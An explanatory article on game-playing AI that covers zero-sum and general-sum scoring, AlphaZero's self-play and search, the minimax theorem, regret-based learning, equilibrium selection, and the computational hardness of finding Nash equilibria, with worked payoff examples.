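# Game-playing AI beyond zero-sum games: score vectors and outcomes other than win or loss

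## Games, payoffs and the meaning of zero-sum

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play board, card and video games. Many of its strongest programs learned mainly by playing against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. The field drew worldwide attention in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) uses two-player games to explain the methods behind that match.

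Chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) each set one player against another, and whatever one side gains the other loses. Game theorists call such games zero-sum. They suit a learning program well because one number is enough to describe how good a position is, since the opponent's prospects are the same number with the sign reversed. Many games differ from this pattern. Some have more than two players, some let both sides come out ahead or both behind, and others keep two opposed players but end in a score rather than just a win or a loss. People often confuse these differences, and telling them apart takes a few terms from game theory.

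### A small game in full

In *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, Apt and Simon (2022) define a game as a set of players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. The payoff, or utility, is the number that a player tries to maximise. In Matching Pennies, one of their examples, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

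| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row plays tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Each cell holds a score vector, a list with one payoff per player (here the row player's comes first). A best response is a strategy that earns a player at least as much as any alternative, given what the others do. Row's best response to heads is heads, while Column's best response to heads is tails. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

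None of the four cells is an equilibrium, because in each of them the loser would have done better by turning the coin over. Apt and Simon allow only definite choices, so Matching Pennies has no equilibrium under their definition. It does have one if the players may randomise. When both toss their coins fairly, each earns 0 on average, and neither can improve on that by playing differently. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if randomising is allowed. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) takes this result as a starting point. Players who randomise compare average payoffs, so the distances between payoffs matter as well as their order.

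In chess, unlike Matching Pennies, the players take turns and see each other's moves. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree, with a position at each branching point and a score vector at the end of every branch. A strategy is a complete plan that gives a move for every position in which the player might have to choose. Suppose Row in Matching Pennies has to show the coin first. Column still has only two moves but now has four strategies, since a plan must include a reply to heads and a reply to tails. The plan "tails after heads, heads after tails" wins every time. A full strategy for chess would be far too long to write down, so a program works out each move when the position arises.

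### What the payoffs add up to

Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, describe a software library for research on learning in games, and they sort games by the sum of the payoffs. Write uᵢ(z) for the payoff of player i when the game ends in z. A game with n players is constant-sum if

u₁(z) + u₂(z) + … + uₙ(z) = k

for the same number k at every possible end z. It is zero-sum if k is 0. A general-sum game puts no condition on the total. At the far end from conflict lie identical-interest games, in which all players receive the same payoff however the game ends.

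In the Ultimatum game, another of Apt and Simon's examples, the first player proposes to keep x percent of some good. If the second player accepts, the score vector is (x, 100 − x); if the second player refuses, it is (0, 0). The game is not constant-sum, because the scores add up to 100 after an acceptance and 0 after a refusal. A refusal is worse for both players than any split that gives each of them something, whereas in a two-player constant-sum game no outcome can be worse for both players than another.

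The value of k in a constant-sum game makes no difference to play, because payoffs have no natural unit or zero point. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, scales or shifts every average in the same way, so the player still ranks results and gambles between them in the same order. For example, adding 1 to each payoff in Matching Pennies and then halving it makes a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. The payoffs in each cell now add up to 1, but the players face the same decision. Subtracting k from all of one player's payoffs turns any constant-sum game into a zero-sum game with the same best responses and equilibria.

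Tewolde examines which changes to payoffs don't affect players' best responses. If payoffs are in dollars, player 1's best responses stay the same when player 1's payoffs are all multiplied by 5. They also stay the same if player 1 gets an extra 10 dollars whenever player 2 picks a particular strategy, because player 1 can't influence that choice. The extra money can turn a zero-sum game into one where the players' payoffs no longer add up to the same total in every outcome, yet the players still choose as before. Tewolde proved that, among transformations that rewrite each player's payoffs entry by entry, only these kinds of rescalings and shifts preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. A designer who squares the scores or replaces them with finishing ranks may therefore change the game's equilibria.

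### Chess points and football points

Under the Laws of Chess set by FIDE, the international chess federation, a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, unless the rules of an event provide otherwise. The two players' scores normally add up to 1. Doubling each score and subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1, so the two scores then add up to zero. The exceptions are penalties; for instance, an arbiter may take points from an offender, and if both players persistently refuse to obey the Laws, both lose. The original scores can then add up to less than 1, but a program cannot reach such a result by moving pieces.

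U.S. Soccer's *Everything You Need to Know* (2026), a guide to the group stage of the men's football World Cup, lists three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. A decisive match therefore distributes three points and a draw only two. A group of four teams plays six matches, so its total ranges from 12 to 18 points, whereas six games of chess, penalties aside, always distribute six.

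A football win earns three points, a draw one and a loss none. The two teams rank these results in opposite orders, but they can prefer the same option when the choice includes a gamble. An even chance of winning or losing is worth 1.5 points on average to each team, and a certain draw is worth 1, so both would prefer the gamble. Two chess players would be indifferent, because both options are worth half a point on average.

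Game theorists had relied since the 1950s on the claim that any two-player game of pure opposition can be made zero-sum by rescaling and shifting the payoffs, but a proof for games with finitely many actions appeared only in 2009. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves a more general result. If the two players' preferences are exactly opposed, over randomised strategies as well as definite ones, then the second player's payoff equals −α times the first player's plus β, for some constants α > 0 and β. The converse also holds. Football's points, 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, cannot be made zero-sum in this way. The results (3, 0) and (0, 3) force α = 1 and β = 3, so if one team gets 1 point for a draw, the other would have to get 2, but the rules give it 1.

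This assumes that the teams want points. In a World Cup group they presumably want to advance, which the top two teams in each group are guaranteed to do. If a draw in the last match would send both teams through, that match has its own payoff structure. A chess tournament could also adopt 3-1-0 scoring, since FIDE allows it. This would make the game non-zero-sum without changing the board or the legal moves.

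### Three separate changes

A game can differ from chess by having more than two players, payoffs whose sum varies, or results recorded more finely than win, draw or loss, and each of these can occur without the others.

| Game and scoring | Players | Sum of payoffs | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1-½-0 | 2 | constant | win, draw, loss |
| Go, with the point margin as payoff | 2 | constant | many |
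| Football match, 3-1-0 | 2 | varies | win, draw, loss |
| Ultimatum game | 2 | varies | many |
| Diplomacy, one point for the winner or split equally in a draw | 7 | constant | win, shared draw, loss |
| Poker with three players, chips won or lost | 3 | constant | many |
| Three-player tic-tac-toe, 1 for a win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a loss | 3 | varies | win, tie, loss |
| Hanabi, one score for the whole team | 2 to 5 | varies | many |

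Go scored by margin differs least from an ordinary win-or-loss game. A player who wins by seven points gets 7 and the opponent gets −7, so the game is still zero-sum, but a player may prefer a risky line that could win by a lot to a safe one that would win by a little. Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest among European powers, has seven players instead of two. With the scoring in the table, their payoffs always add up to 1. Hanabi is a cooperative card game, so the players' interests don't conflict.

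In *Multiplayer AlphaZero*, Petosa and Balch (2019) score a win for the first player in three-player tic-tac-toe as (1, −1, −1) and a tie as (0, 0, 0), and remark that this "incidentally" gives up the zero-sum condition. The payoffs add up to −1 after a win and 0 after a tie, and rescaling each player's payoffs by a positive weight cannot make the totals equal. With weights a, b and c, a win by the first player matches a tie only if a = b + c, and a win by the second only if b = a + c. Together those equations force c to be zero. Under this scoring, a lottery that gives each player a one-in-three chance of winning is worth −⅓ to everyone, so all three prefer a tie. Football's points system instead favours decisive results.

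In a constant-sum game with more than two players, two of them can gain together at the expense of a third. Lanctot and colleagues describe constant-sum games as strictly competitive, which is accurate for two players. But a four-player card game between two partnerships might pay (1, 1, −1, −1), which adds up to zero although partners have identical interests. For this reason, Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the theory of learning with several agents, class competing teams as "mixed", along with general-sum games, rather than as fully competitive. They also observe that most research on competitive settings covers only two agents, and that theory for two-player zero-sum games is far ahead of theory for general-sum games with more than two. That comparison changes both the number of players and whether the game is zero-sum, so it does not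 settle how much of the difficulty comes from either.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, is the usual starting point for self-play in board games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of a game but no examples of human play. Its neural network takes a position s and produces two outputs. The policy head assigns a probability to each legal move, as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value head produces a single number v, an estimate of the final result for the player whose turn it is.

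Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations selectively and averages the results found below each move. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each step it takes the move a with the highest value of a formula that Petosa and Balch give, in slightly simplified form, as

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)).

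Q is the average result the search has found so far after that move, P is the policy head's probability for it, and N is the number of earlier visits. The constant C sets how much the search explores. A move with few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as visits increase. When the walk reaches a new position, the value head evaluates it, and the program includes the estimate in the average for each move on the path, reversing its sign at every other move because the players alternate. Older forms of MCTS instead played random moves from that point to the end of the game.

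During training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. The share of visits that each move received forms a probability distribution π, and the program drew its move from π, playing both sides in this way until the game was over. The rules then gave the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Each position in the game became a training example, paired with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

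(z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy head's probabilities p towards the moves the search favoured, and the third keeps the parameters small. Search tends to find better moves than the policy head alone, so imitating the search improves the network, and a better network in turn improves the search. New games always use the latest parameters. In chess, training took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialised processors. The trained program won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program.

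The game's scoring enters this loop only through z. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, estimated the probability of winning, which is enough when every game has a winner. AlphaZero estimates the expected result, which Silver and colleagues chose to allow for "draws or potentially other outcomes". A value of 0 can then mean either a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing, which are worth the same under chess scoring. A winning margin, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, could replace z without changing the structure of the network or the search. Football's points system or a third player would require changes to that structure, because reversing the sign of v would no longer give the other side's payoff.

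## Why self-play systems assume two players and a zero sum

AlphaZero needs only one value per position because its games have two players whose payoffs sum to zero. The same assumptions let a search program skip large parts of the game tree. Most of the theory explaining why self-play should prepare a program for unfamiliar opponents also depends on these assumptions.

### One value and one network

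Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write the value of a position s under perfect play as

V\*(s) = max over moves a of [R(s,a) − γ · V\*(f(s,a))].

Here f(s,a) is the position after move a, and R(s,a) is the player's immediate reward for making that move, which in chess is zero until the game ends. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and can make later rewards count for less. V\* is the value of a position to the player whose turn it is. Each move passes the turn to the opponent, so the program reverses the sign of the resulting position's value before comparing moves. If three moves lead to positions worth 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 to the opponent, they are worth −0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 to the player choosing. The second move is best, so the current position is worth 0.1. This convention, called negamax, lets programmers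 use the same rule for both players instead of one rule for the player who maximises the value and another for the player who minimises it.

A program can also use one network for both sides. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, represents a chess position as a pair (x, y), where x lists one player's pieces and y the other's. To choose a move for the other side, the program swaps the pair to (y, x) and applies the same policy. Every position in a self-play game can then train the same network. Sharing the network this way relies on the symmetry of chess, whereas the sign flip relies on the zero sum. In a zero-sum game where one side hunts and the other hides, the network would also need the player's role as an input, but the sign flip would still work.

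The rules of the game can change considerably without affecting this arrangement. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) studies alternative rules for chess, and its network still produces a single value between −1 and 1.

Boige and his co-authors tested how well a program could learn from negamax alone, without AlphaZero's tree search during training. For each position in self-play, their program evaluated every legal move once with the current network, reversed the signs and took the best result as the training target. They compared this method with their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and on 7×7 Hex, a game of connecting opposite edges of the board. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so the researchers could check each network's values against the correct ones. The simpler method learned more accurate values in both games.

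It also played well while looking only one move ahead. On a scale from −1 to 1, it scored −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex against AlphaZero with 512 simulations per move. It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. In Othello and 9×9 Go, one-move lookahead was weaker than MiniZero, an AlphaZero-style program with tree search, but MiniZero improved when the researchers gave its search the simpler method's values.

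The sign flip may help keep such learning stable. A program that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. When the sign changes at each turn, an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier, so errors may partly cancel instead of accumulating. Boige and colleagues hypothesize this, but their experiments did not isolate the effect.

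### Cutting branches from the tree

Suppose a program can play A or B, the opponent replies, and the game ends. The program examines the endings from top to bottom.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Program's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 3 |
| A | A2 | 5 |
| B | B1 | 2 |
| B | B2 | not examined |
| B | B3 | not examined |

The opponent would answer A with A1, because losing 3 is better than losing 5, so A is worth 3 to the program. If the program plays B, the opponent can limit it to 2 by replying B1. The opponent would choose B2 or B3 only if that left the program with less, so B is worth at most 2. The program can therefore reject B without examining B2 or B3.

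This method is alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the payoff the program is already guaranteed, here 3, and beta is the corresponding limit for the opponent. The pruned search finds the same value as a full one, but how much work it saves depends on the order of the moves. If B2 gave the program 7 and came before B1, the program would have to keep searching. Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, a doctoral thesis on two-player zero-sum games, that alpha-beta may need to visit only about the square root of the number of positions in the tree. In the best case, that would be about a thousand out of a million.

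The cut is safe only because the opponent's gain is the program's loss. With separate payoffs, B2 might give the program 9 and also suit the opponent better than B1. The opponent would then choose B2, and the program would have discarded its best move. Max^n, the usual tree search for players with separate payoffs, therefore can't make this cut.

### The minimax theorem in a small game

In this version of Matching Pennies, Row gets 2 instead of 1 for a match on heads. The table gives Row's payoffs, and Column's are their negatives.

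| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays heads** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row plays tails** | −1 | 1 |

A maximin strategy maximises the payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. If Row always plays the same side, Column can win every time, so Row can guarantee only −1. Row can do better by randomising. If Row plays heads with probability p, Row's average payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 when Column plays heads, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p when Column plays tails. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at p = 2/5. Row then earns 1/5 on average whatever Column does.

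Row plays heads less than half the time, even though it has the bigger prize, because Column would respond to more frequent heads by showing tails. The same calculation gives Column a 2/5 probability of heads too, which holds Row to an average of 1/5 whichever side Row shows. The highest average Row can guarantee is therefore 1/5, which is also the lowest average to which Column can hold Row.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this is true of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Write u(x, y) for Row's average payoff when the players use the randomised strategies x and y. The minimax theorem is

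max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

On the left, Row commits to a strategy first and Column picks the most damaging reply. On the right, Column commits first. The number v is the value of the game. Going second can never hurt, and by the theorem it doesn't help either, as long as the first player reveals only the probabilities and not the result of the coin toss. If the players could not randomise, the left side here would be −1 and the right side 1.

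### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if both strategies are maximin. Schmid proves both directions. The proof that equilibrium strategies are maximin, which is the direction that matters most for self-play, takes only a few lines.

Let (x\*, y\*) be an equilibrium, and let w be Row's payoff in it. Column cannot gain by changing strategy, and Column gains exactly when Row loses. So u(x\*, y) ≥ w for every y, which means x\* guarantees Row at least w. Row also cannot gain by changing strategy, so u(x, y\*) ≤ w for every x. No strategy can guarantee Row more than w, because Column might play y\*. Hence x\* is a maximin strategy and w is the value v, so every equilibrium gives Row the same payoff. The same argument works for Column.

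Equilibria are also interchangeable. Suppose (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria, and Row plays x₁ while Column plays y₂. Row's strategy guarantees at least v and Column's allows at most v, so Row gets exactly v. If Row switched, y₂ would still allow at most v, and if Column switched, x₁ would still guarantee at least v. Neither player can gain by switching, so (x₁, y₂) is an equilibrium. Two separately trained programs therefore don't need to have learned the same equilibrium. Coordination games lack this property, so two players who have learned different equilibria can both get nothing.

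A program trained by self-play has only played against itself, which would normally prepare it poorly for other opponents. In two-player constant-sum games, the maximin guarantee removes this problem. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, point out that if self-play has reached equilibrium, the resulting strategy secures at least the value of the game against any later opponent. If the program plays each side equally often, it cannot lose on average, because the values for the two sides add up to zero.

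Schmid gives this guarantee as the first reason for limiting the thesis to such games. The second is that an algorithm can find equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the game, although the full tree of a game like poker is enormous. The third is that researchers do not agree on what a good strategy is in games with more than two players.

A guarantee is different from doing as well as possible against a particular opponent. Suppose Column always plays heads in the game above:

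| Row's strategy | Average against a Column who always plays heads | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with probability 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Heads with probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always heads | 2 | −1 |

The maximin strategy earns the least against this weak opponent. It is the right choice for a player who knows nothing about the opponent, but a player who has spotted an opponent's mistake can do better by taking a risk.

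### From low regret to equilibrium

A learning program can find an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game by keeping its regret low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. Each program can keep its own regret low without trying to find an equilibrium, and if both do so, their average strategies come close to one.

Suppose Row and Column play T rounds with strategies x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of these strategies, and let ū be Row's average payoff. If Row's regret is at most ε per round, then

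u(x, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε for every x,

because the average payoff of a fixed x against all of Column's strategies equals its payoff against their average. Column's payoffs are the negatives of Row's, so if Column's regret is also at most ε per round, then

u(x̄, y) ≥ ū − ε for every y.

Setting y = ȳ in the second line gives ū ≤ u(x̄, ȳ) + ε. Substituting this into the first line gives u(x, ȳ) ≤ u(x̄, ȳ) + 2ε, so Row can gain at most 2ε by switching from x̄. Setting x = x̄ in the first line gives the same limit for Column. The average strategies therefore form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone. The proof depends on the zero sum because it uses the same ū in both lines.

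*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) credits the theorem to a 1999 paper by Freund and Schapire and gives a slightly sharper bound, the sum of the two players' average regrets. The guarantee weakens gradually as the game departs from zero-sum. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) proves that if the payoffs always add up to within δ of zero, the average strategies form a 2(ε + δ)-Nash equilibrium. In general-sum games and games with more players, low regret usually leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which offers much weaker guarantees.

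The modified pennies game shows why a program's learning method matters. If both players start with heads and then always make the best reply to the other's previous choice, their choices repeat every four rounds.

| Round | Row | Column | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 2 |
| 2 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 3 | tails | tails | 1 |
| 4 | tails | heads | −1 |

Row averages 1/4 but would have averaged 1/2 by always playing heads, so Row's regret is 1/4 per round. Column averages −1/4 but would have averaged 0 by always playing tails, so Column's regret is also 1/4 per round. By the theorem, either player can gain at most 1/2 by switching away from the average strategies, and the actual gain is 1/4. As the cycle continues, the players' regret per round does not fall, and their average strategies stay at 1/2 instead of approaching 2/5.

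Fictitious play fixes this by replying to the opponent's average past play instead of the latest move. In finite two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Another method, exponential weights, gives more probability to actions that would have earned more so far. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) shows that, with payoffs between −1 and 1 and at most n actions per player, this method needs on the order of (log n)/ε² rounds to come within ε of equilibrium. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, while doubling the number of actions adds comparatively few.

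### Why chess doesn't need bluffing

Chess and Go need neither regret nor randomised strategies, at least in theory. Both players see the whole board and move in turn, so backward induction is enough. The method starts with the positions at the end of the game, where the rules give the payoffs. It then moves back one step, chooses the best move in each position and records its value, and repeats this until it reaches the start. Players gain nothing by being unpredictable, because the opponent sees each move before replying. The best move in a position also doesn't depend on what the players would have done elsewhere in the tree.

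Connect Four has about 10¹² positions, and the solver that Boige and his co-authors used can evaluate any of them in under a second. Chess and Go have far too many positions for this, so AlphaZero relies on estimated values.

In the modified pennies game, backward induction would give Row −1 if Row had to reveal the coin first and 1 if Column did. When both choices are hidden, the game's value to Row is 1/5, which the players can reach only by randomising.

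In poker, a program cannot solve each situation separately, as it could in chess, because the cards are hidden. Kuhn poker, a tiny version that researchers often use for tests, has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the first player may then bet another chip. If the first player bet only with the king, the bet would reveal it, and an opponent with the queen would always fold. So the first player sometimes bluffs with the jack. An opponent with the queen who faces a bet must add one chip for the chance to win three, and breaks even if one bet in four is a bluff. In equilibrium, the first player therefore bets three times as often with the king as with the jack. How to play the jack thus depends on how the same player would have played the king.

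Murphy writes that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with full information, but can cycle in games such as poker. Schmid adds that even with full information, convergence is certain on the condition that each new best response also plays well in positions that the current opponent would never reach. In one of Schmid's examples, the first player goes left or right and the second player replies. A best response to "left" needs a good reply only to left, so its reply to right can be a blunder. The first player then switches to the right, the second player corrects that reply but starts to blunder on the left, and the cycle begins again. Even the average strategy remains easy to exploit.

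Researchers developed counterfactual regret minimisation for games with hidden information. It tracks regret separately at each decision a player might face. The players' average strategies approach an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game in which the players remember what they have seen and done. DeepStack combined this idea with search and neural networks, and became the first program to beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

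### Does it matter which equilibrium a program learns?

If two strategies x₁ and x₂ both guarantee a player the value of the game, then so does tossing a coin to choose between them. A two-player zero-sum game therefore has either one equilibrium or infinitely many. In Kuhn poker, the first player may bluff with the jack at any rate from 0 to 1/3, as long as they adjust the rest of their strategy to match. In each of these equilibria, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

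*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested whether a designer can choose which equilibrium self-play reaches. Regularised self-play is the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the hidden-information board game Stratego at master level. Each update pulls the policy towards a slowly changing reference policy, and this pull prevents the endless cycling of simpler methods. Leal set the reference at a chosen equilibrium and let training continue as usual.

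On five small games, including Kuhn poker, the trained policy missed the requested equilibrium by an average of 0.007, measured in a quantity such as the bluffing rate. The reference determined where the policy finished, regardless of where it started. When Leal started the policy at a bluffing rate of 0.05 and set the reference at 0.30, the policy finished at 0.30. When Leal swapped the two rates, it finished at 0.05. Steering was less reliable in one of the other games, where requests near the edge of the range led to a different equilibrium.

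In Kuhn poker, the first player's worst-case payoff, against the strongest possible opponent, stayed at about −1/18 across nine bluffing rates, varying by only 0.00014. As Leal acknowledges, this had to happen if training reached an equilibrium, because all the equilibria have the same value. The payoff did change with the bluffing rate against fixed opponents that were not playing an equilibrium strategy, such as one that folded too often. This second finding is more useful, because it means a designer can pick an equilibrium that suits the expected opponent's mistakes without lowering the worst-case payoff.

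### Ideal algorithms and trained networks

The theorems describe algorithms that compute best responses exactly or drive regret towards zero everywhere. Training runs can fall short of this even in tiny games. Leal's games had between 2 and 12 decision points, and the program calculated every payoff exactly, but with the settings from earlier work, training still failed to converge in two of them. The players in those games could have gained a total of 0.18 to 0.33 by switching to best responses, compared with a typical figure of 0.00005 in the steering experiments. A smaller step size solved the problem. Leal caught the failure by calculating exact best responses, which is practical only in small games.

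A Go network trains on a tiny fraction of the possible positions and has to generalize from them to evaluate the rest. Search corrects only some of its mistakes. In Connect Four and Hex, Boige and his co-authors replaced AlphaZero's value estimates with more accurate ones of their own and kept its policy and search. The program then made fewer errors against a perfect opponent at every amount of search they tried, so search had not made up for the weaker estimates.

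The natural measure of a strategy's distance from equilibrium is exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent can gain against it. Calculating it exactly requires going through the entire game tree, so nobody can do it for Go. Researchers can instead train a second program to beat a fixed one, and the second program's winnings give a lower bound on the first's exploitability. Idealised self-play provably converges to an equilibrium, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) found that superhuman Go programs lose to opponents trained specifically to beat them.

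A program that suffers such a defeat can still be strong in the ordinary sense. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the same exploitability, since a perfect opponent would beat either every time, but the first is clearly the better chess player.

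## Which guarantees fail in other games

Two agents can each learn an equilibrium strategy through self-play and still get the worst possible result when they play each other. MacQueen and Wright show this with a coordination game in which each player chooses a or b. Both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
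| **Row plays b** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two self-play runs differ only in their random seed, and both copies end up playing a in one run and b in the other. In each run the agents earn 1 every time and neither could gain by changing alone, so each run has reached a Nash equilibrium. When an agent that learned a meets one that learned b, both score 0. Longer training would not have helped, because neither agent could have improved its score against its own copy.

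In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium has the same value, and players can combine strategies from different equilibria. The coordination game has neither property. In one of its equilibria, both players toss a fair coin and average only ½ each, half what they score by agreeing on a or b. The coin toss is the maximin strategy because it averages ½ whatever the other player does, while always playing a guarantees only 0. Self-play tends to move away from this safe strategy because agreeing on a or b scores higher during training.

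Nash equilibrium is the standard goal for algorithms that train several agents, according to a survey by Zhang and colleagues, although a game may have more than one equilibrium.

### Three players and a zero sum

The payoffs in the coordination game add up to either 2 or 0, so the varying total might seem to be the problem. It is easy to remove. Add a third player who has no choices to make and whose payoff is

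u₃ = −(u₁ + u₂).

A match now gives the score vector (1, 1, −2) and a mismatch gives (0, 0, 0), so the game is zero-sum. The two original players still face the same decisions and have the same equilibria, and separately trained agents can still fail to match. Adding a third player in this way turns any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game. With three or more players, being zero-sum therefore doesn't rule out any of the difficulties of general-sum games.

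The same problem can appear when all three players make choices. Suppose each player turns a coin to heads or tails. If one coin differs from the other two, its owner pays 1 to each of the other players, and if all three match, nobody pays. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses 2. Everyone showing tails is an equilibrium for the same reason. An agent that learned heads in self-play will lose 2 in every round against two agents that learned tails.

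No strategy in this game guarantees a player an average score of at least 0, as some strategy does in every symmetric two-player zero-sum game. A player who tosses a fair coin loses 1 on average against two opponents who always show tails, and any other strategy does worse against some pair of opponents.

*Securing Equal Share* (2024) proves that in symmetric games with more than two players, neither classical equilibrium concepts nor self-play from scratch guarantees an equal share of the payoffs. In experiments on two simple games, the self-play methods behind earlier leading systems sometimes got less than an equal share, while an algorithm that adapts to its opponents with no-regret learning always achieved one. Adapting also works in the coin game if the opponents are consistent. For example, after a few rounds against two players who always show tails, an agent can start showing tails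 too.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Finding an equilibrium is also harder in other games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a computer can use linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. Row chooses a probability for each action and a number w, maximising w while averaging at least w against each of Column's actions. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table.

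Linear programming can find Row's best mixture in a zero-sum game because Column wants to hold Row's payoff down. In a general-sum game Column has other aims, so Row's best mixture depends on Column's, which in turn depends on Row's. Given the actions each player uses with positive probability, linear programming can still find the probabilities. But a player with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ possible sets of actions to check.

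Computer scientists describe this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. Its model problem, End-of-Line, uses a huge network of one-way links where each point has at most one link in and one link out. A short program can compute the neighbours of any point. Given a point where a line starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or stops. Such a point must exist because the network is finite, so the line must end. But the line may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a general shortcut to its end.

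A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD itself. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) credits this result to Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and to Chen, Deng and Teng. The problem is just as hard in three-player zero-sum games because of the passive-player trick.

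Nobody has proved that PPAD problems have no fast algorithm, though there is some evidence that they don't. *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (2022) links the difficulty of PPAD to two problems that cryptographers believe are hard. PPAD-hardness also describes only the hardest games of a given size, so a particular game may be much easier.

### How close can an algorithm get?

A program might settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an older method that Li and Li describe achieves ε = ½ for any two-player game in three steps:

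1. Row picks any strategy x, and Column picks a best response y.
2. Row picks a best response x′ to y.
3. Row plays x half the time and x′ half the time, while Column plays y.

Row plays a best response half the time and could gain at most 1 by switching strategies in the other half. Column's y is a best response to x, so Column could gain only when Row plays x′, and then by at most 1. Neither player can therefore gain more than ½ on average.

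Better methods had reached ⅓ by 2023. Li and Li lowered this to about 0.31 with an algorithm that OpenAI's Codex helped them design and prove correct. Their result settled a long-standing open problem, but a player who can still gain 31 percent of the payoff range by changing strategy is far from equilibrium.

For smaller errors, the best general approach dates from 2003. Every two-player game with N actions per player has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only about (log N)/ε² actions, so a program can find one by searching through all sets of that size. With 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1, each set still contains about 700 actions, ignoring constants. The running time is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that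 for some fixed error no algorithm can do substantially better, assuming that End-of-Line takes close to exponential time, which is called the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, or PPAD-ETH.

Several results from 2026 bear on how firm these limits are. In October, OpenAI said its models had generated a proof that the original Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). That hypothesis concerns a different problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result does not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because the reported algorithms save only modest factors in the exponent, which PPAD-ETH already allows.

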